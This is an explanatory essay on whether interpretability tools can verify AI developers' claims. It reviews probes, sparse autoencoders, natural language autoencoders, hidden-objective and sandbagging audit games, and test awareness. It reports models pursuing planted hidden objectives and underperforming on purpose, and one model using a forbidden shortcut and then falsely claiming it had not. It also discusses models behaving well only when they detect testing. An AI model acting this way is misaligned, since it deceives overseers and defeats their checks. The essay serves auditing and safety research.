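Interpretability research uses a model's weights and activations to try to explain why it behaves as it does. Some claims in developers' documents can't be checked without this research. Chip accounting can lead an auditor to a model, and attestation can confirm that customers are using that model, but neither explains the model's behavior.

### Explanations that mislead

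In 2020, Brundage and colleagues expected interpretability to become a key part of audits in sensitive fields, and asked developers and funders to direct interpretability research towards risk assessment and auditing. They did not think every system needed to be interpretable, because people might reasonably use a model with a long record of good performance even if nobody could explain it, and explanations can have drawbacks, such as reduced privacy. Explanations matter more where a wrong prediction could injure someone, or where a person refused a loan needs to know what to change.

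Brundage and colleagues wanted explanations to be understandable and faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer, and warned that a misleading explanation could create "unjustified trust". Faithfulness is hard to check because doing so requires knowing how the model works, and anyone who already knew that would not need the explanation.

This had already happened with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. People tended to judge these maps by eye. If the model answered "bird" and the map outlined the bird, the map looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tried two controls. They replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, which should ruin any map that depends on what the model has learned. They also trained models on images with shuffled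 labels, which the models could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from models trained on the correct labels.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change when the model's weights became random. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Some of the remaining methods produced different numbers, but the outline of the bird was still visible. This is partly because one of these methods multiplies each pixel's brightness by the model's sensitivity to that pixel. A black pixel has a brightness of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background gives a digit-shaped map even if the model has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

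A method can pass these tests and still mislead, as the gradient can in the loan model used earlier. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 who lives outside the district, *b* is −1, which the model turns into 0. A tiny change in *p* leaves *b* negative, so the score stays the same and the gradient for the district is zero. An auditor who relied on the gradient would conclude that the district didn't matter, although moving this applicant into the district turns an approval into a refusal.

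### Claims that outputs cannot settle

An auditor can check whether a model refuses certain requests by making them. She needs internal evidence when the same outputs have two different explanations. A model may behave well in a safety test because it is safe, or because it has detected that it is being tested. If it agrees with a user's false statement, it may be mistaken or it may be flattering the user. A model with a hidden objective may be helpful as long as helpfulness serves that objective, and a model may misbehave only on inputs that no tester has thought of.

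An auditor can't resolve the doubt by asking the model, because the model's honesty is part of what the auditor is checking. Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

### Three ways to read activations

The simplest method is a **probe**, a small program that can predict something, such as a user's politics, from a model's activations. To build one that detects dishonesty, an auditor collects statements she knows to be honest or dishonest, records the model's activations on each, and finds a formula that separates the two groups. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (1, 4) for honest statements and (3, 2) for dishonest ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3 for the average honest statement and 1 for the average dishonest one, so she could set the dividing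 line halfway, at −1. The probe would flag an activation of (4, 2) as dishonest because its score, 2, is above that line.

To confirm that the probe works, she needs fresh examples with known answers, including many honest ones that resemble what she will meet in the audit. False alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose a probe catches 90% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, then in 100,000 answers the probe will flag 90 dishonest ones and 999 honest ones.

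A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** offers a list of concepts without being told which to find. It exists because a single number in an activation usually takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and store the activations.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation by adding up a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary that it learns as it goes.
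3. Label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. An AI model usually does this.
4. During the audit, list the features active in a suspicious response.

Both the labels and the dictionary are interpretations. Suppose the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An activation of (3, 3) could be three of the first plus three of the second, or three of the third. The autoencoder will use the third because it is trained to use few features, but the model may not represent the activation that way.

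An auditor can test a feature's label by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A bigger problem is that many features may not have been found. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If an auditor sees no active feature for deception, the reason may be that the relevant feature hasn't been identified.

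Newer tools describe activations in words. Activation oracles answer an auditor's questions about an activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describe an activation without being asked a question. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

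This training doesn't reward truth, and the descriptions contain many invented details. Given a text on Korean history, an NLA may name a source that the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a scoring model could pick out the true description of an activation. The model picked it in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims inserted, the model picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The description evidently carries enough information to identify the activation, but an auditor shouldn't rely on any one sentence in it.

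Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, and look for confirmation elsewhere. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that people could check.

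They may not have needed the NLA to find the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four of the published cases, including this one, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### One planted objective and four teams

To measure how well these methods work, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

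The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the AI that rates answers during training, by exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers had invented 52 such errors and taught the model to act on 47 of them. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes or avoid advising people to see a doctor. A team could notice several of these oddities without discovering the objective that connected them.

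*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. According to Amodei, some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But the experiment can't show how much of their success came from the weights rather than the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task had until then relied crucially on the data.

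AI agents repeated the audit that the human teams had done. Agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the audit. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the invented errors, they did well by searching it, and the NLA added nothing.

This is the best result so far for a tool that reads activations, but the team had help from earlier research. Activations come from a particular layer, or stage, of a model's computation, and the team used a layer where that research had already located a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual quirks but not about the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

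### Fifty-six models with known faults

Testing a single model is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models seldom disclosed these behaviours when asked. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, a more lenient standard than most auditors' clients would accept.

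| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts that make the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts with the opening of the model's reply already written | 51.6% |
| An adjustment to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

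The three best tools were all black-box and used a second AI to write the prompts. But they need more control over the conversation's format than a chat product usually allows, so an ordinary customer might not be able to use them.

White-box tools helped with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on a second group, and on the other two they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points. The effect depended heavily on how Sheshadri and his colleagues had trained the models. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble, so an auditor can't assume the tools will help.

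In the easiest group, one model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent noticed this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but making the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

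The agent caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that hides what it can do during testing is **sandbagging**, which would undermine a developer's claim that the model can't do something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to work out which ones did. The second team had 160 hours of work for the first round and 80 more for the second.

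| Round | Methods allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes for deception | 1 |
| Second | The same, plus retraining the models | 2 |

Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. In the first round, the testers said they were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. They also suspected all three harmless models.

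The testers had relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, and using them would have made the testers' answers somewhat better. But the probes also raised false alarms over odd habits that the first team had given some of the models, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on them. That was reasonable given the evidence they had, because an auditor who doesn't know how often her tool is wrong will struggle to persuade a developer, or herself, that a model is lying.

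Retraining worked better than reading. Both sandbagging models recovered their full ability on a test after training on a single correct answer to one of its questions. Some of the harmless models also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to a developer or auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because the retrained score is the more cautious one to rely on, whatever caused the jump.

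Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The results looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the testers could have won by using sparse autoencoders. Five models and one team of testers are also too few to estimate how often any of these methods succeeds.

### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. That subject then shows up in the activations even when nothing in the prompt calls for it, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this explains much of the tools' success, and they tested the tools on behaviour that had arisen without being planted.

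In one of their cases, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short piece of code:

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the results run from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the names "max" and "min" suggested that the results would stay between the two values. When the researchers renamed the variables *a* and *b*, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

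They collected many such cases, gave an AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or an NLA. None of the three tools improved predictions about either Gemma or a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and this was true for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

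The tools changed the predictors' answers for the worse about as often as for the better. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected them. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Reading the conversation is a strong baseline for methods that look inside the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a reader could get from the model's input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found tasks where they do add something. For example, Qwen3-8B was generally better at guessing a writer's native language from autoencoder descriptions of its own activations than from the essay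 itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the essay alone. An auditor who can use a strong model may therefore gain less from looking inside a weak one, but she won't have a much stronger model to use when the one she is auditing is itself among the strongest.

In these experiments, the best way to find out why a model did something was to change the prompt and try again, which needs only black-box access. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at one or two dollars per investigation. They accept that tools for looking inside the model matter most where nobody can run such an experiment, and they regard their result as a bad sign for those cases, but not proof. They also limited the tools to reading activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment itself. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*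 (2026) reports a more promising result, that activations can show which internal representations carry the influence of a change, though it studied only one setting and one kind of change.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Whether a model has recognised a test is one of those harder cases. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, it wrote nothing that suggested doubt about the scenario, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is right, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

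Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked across 16 sets of tests for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of any point mentioned being tested. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses on ten of the sets, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned its suspicion. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing tests.

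The rule of counting any of 50 makes the percentages hard to interpret. If a description wrongly mentioned testing once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 would be:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05

The team accepts that the figures are useful only for comparisons, and made three comparisons. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they adjusted the activations towards awareness and fell when they adjusted them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

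*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that none of this shows that the model holds a belief. The measure would move in the same way if the model registered only that a prompt is artificial or laid out like an exam. The objection seems logically right to me, but it matters less for some purposes than for others.

A developer can use the measure to make its tests more realistic whether or not the measure detects the model's belief that it is being tested. To support a claim that the model did not suspect a test, the measure must detect that belief and miss very little. On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant passage.

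### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected that within five to ten years, something like an MRI scan for AI would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power. He reasoned that a deceptive model can control what it writes, so people need evidence that doesn't depend on what it says.

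Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once held the same view. He agreed that outputs are unreliable evidence of a model's intentions, but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. The tools make errors, concepts overlap in the activations, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't easily show that she didn't miss any. He asked whether she would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

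One commenter answered that 99.9% would be enough, because people could then run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. A third argued more convincingly that looking inside helps because companies put great effort into making a model's words sound friendly and much less into shaping its activations, so the activations may be less misleading. That advantage would shrink if developers began training models to look good when examined with these tools.

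Inspection also has a mathematical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain simple models so that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda later added a note saying he had originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable path, which is stronger than the claim Amodei had made. A tool could easily meet Amodei's goal for 2027, which was to detect most problems, without meeting Nanda's standard, which was something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from systems far more intelligent than people.

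Nanda also thinks interpretability is useful as one check among several. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a scan finds 80% of them without false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that a model has one falls from 10% to about 2%. If the model also passes a black-box test that finds half of hidden objectives, and the two methods' misses are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. The checks substantially reduce the risk, but they would be a poor basis for a developer to write "our model has no hidden objective".

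Later evidence has supported Nanda's view on reliability. In December 2025 he announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team would stop trying to understand models completely and instead do work it could test on current ones. He pointed to a case at Anthropic where simple adjustments to a model's activations had worked better than complex methods. He has also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he is a "big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. No tool tested in 2026 reliably detected most faults, and Amodei's date is close.

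Amodei has a stronger case on usefulness than he did in 2025, because NLAs have helped trace real faults in models before release. But more computing power may not be enough to improve them. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, an NLA kept getting better at rebuilding activations, but its descriptions became less useful for some auditing tasks. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, so the researchers did this only briefly at the end, which reduced the number of false claims.

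Nanda made one large exception to his pessimism, because he did not feel able to predict what would happen once large numbers of AI systems were working on interpretability themselves. That exception matters more now that METR has found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Findings a developer publishes about itself

When Anthropic reports what it found inside Claude, it is describing its own product. The company built the NLA, ran it on weights that only it could examine, and used Claude models to grade many of the results. Its researchers checked some of the grading by hand and confirmed several findings with other methods, but those checks were also internal. Outsiders have to take the company's word for a description of activations, just as they do for a test score it reports, even though the description may look like more direct evidence. The findings remain self-reported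 until someone independent can run the method on the same weights.

A developer's choices matter as much here as with test scores. The developer chooses the layer, the points in the text, the wording of the grader's instructions and the examples to publish. In the audit of the planted objective, the output of an NLA on the later layer did not mention the reward model. A developer that had looked only at that layer could have truthfully reported finding no sign of the objective.

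Anthropic has released its NLA training code, along with NLAs for popular open models, so outsiders can test whether the method works in general, as the experiments on Qwen and Gemma did. Karvonen's co-authors include three of the people who developed NLAs. They published a poor result for their own tool, which is a good reason to take their other work seriously. But repeating the experiments on Gemma doesn't show whether Anthropic described Claude correctly.

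Some of the findings are admissions, which makes them more believable. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a coding shortcut, after being told not to, and then wrote in its code that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead its grader. Readers still can't tell how many similar cases there were, or whether the company published the worst.

To check such a finding, an auditor needs either the model's weights or a developer who will train an NLA to her instructions. A file of activations is not enough, because an NLA starts as two copies of the model it describes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tried using one company's model to describe another's activations and concluded that this needs more work. At the least, the auditor could run the developer's own tool on prompts and layers she chooses.

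She would also need to know how often the tool is wrong on models like this one. The developer could give her several variants of the model, some with planted faults and some with harmless oddities, without telling her which were which. Readers could then use her score on those variants to judge how far to trust her verdict on the real model. The British testers could have made better use of their probes if they had known such a score beforehand.

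Even a perfect understanding of a model's internals wouldn't help an auditor check many of a developer's claims. A stolen copy of the weights has the same activations as the original, so activations can't show whether the company's security is good. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in filtering involved safeguards separate from the main model, so studying that model's weights would not have revealed it. Nor would a released model's weights reveal that the company was training another model.
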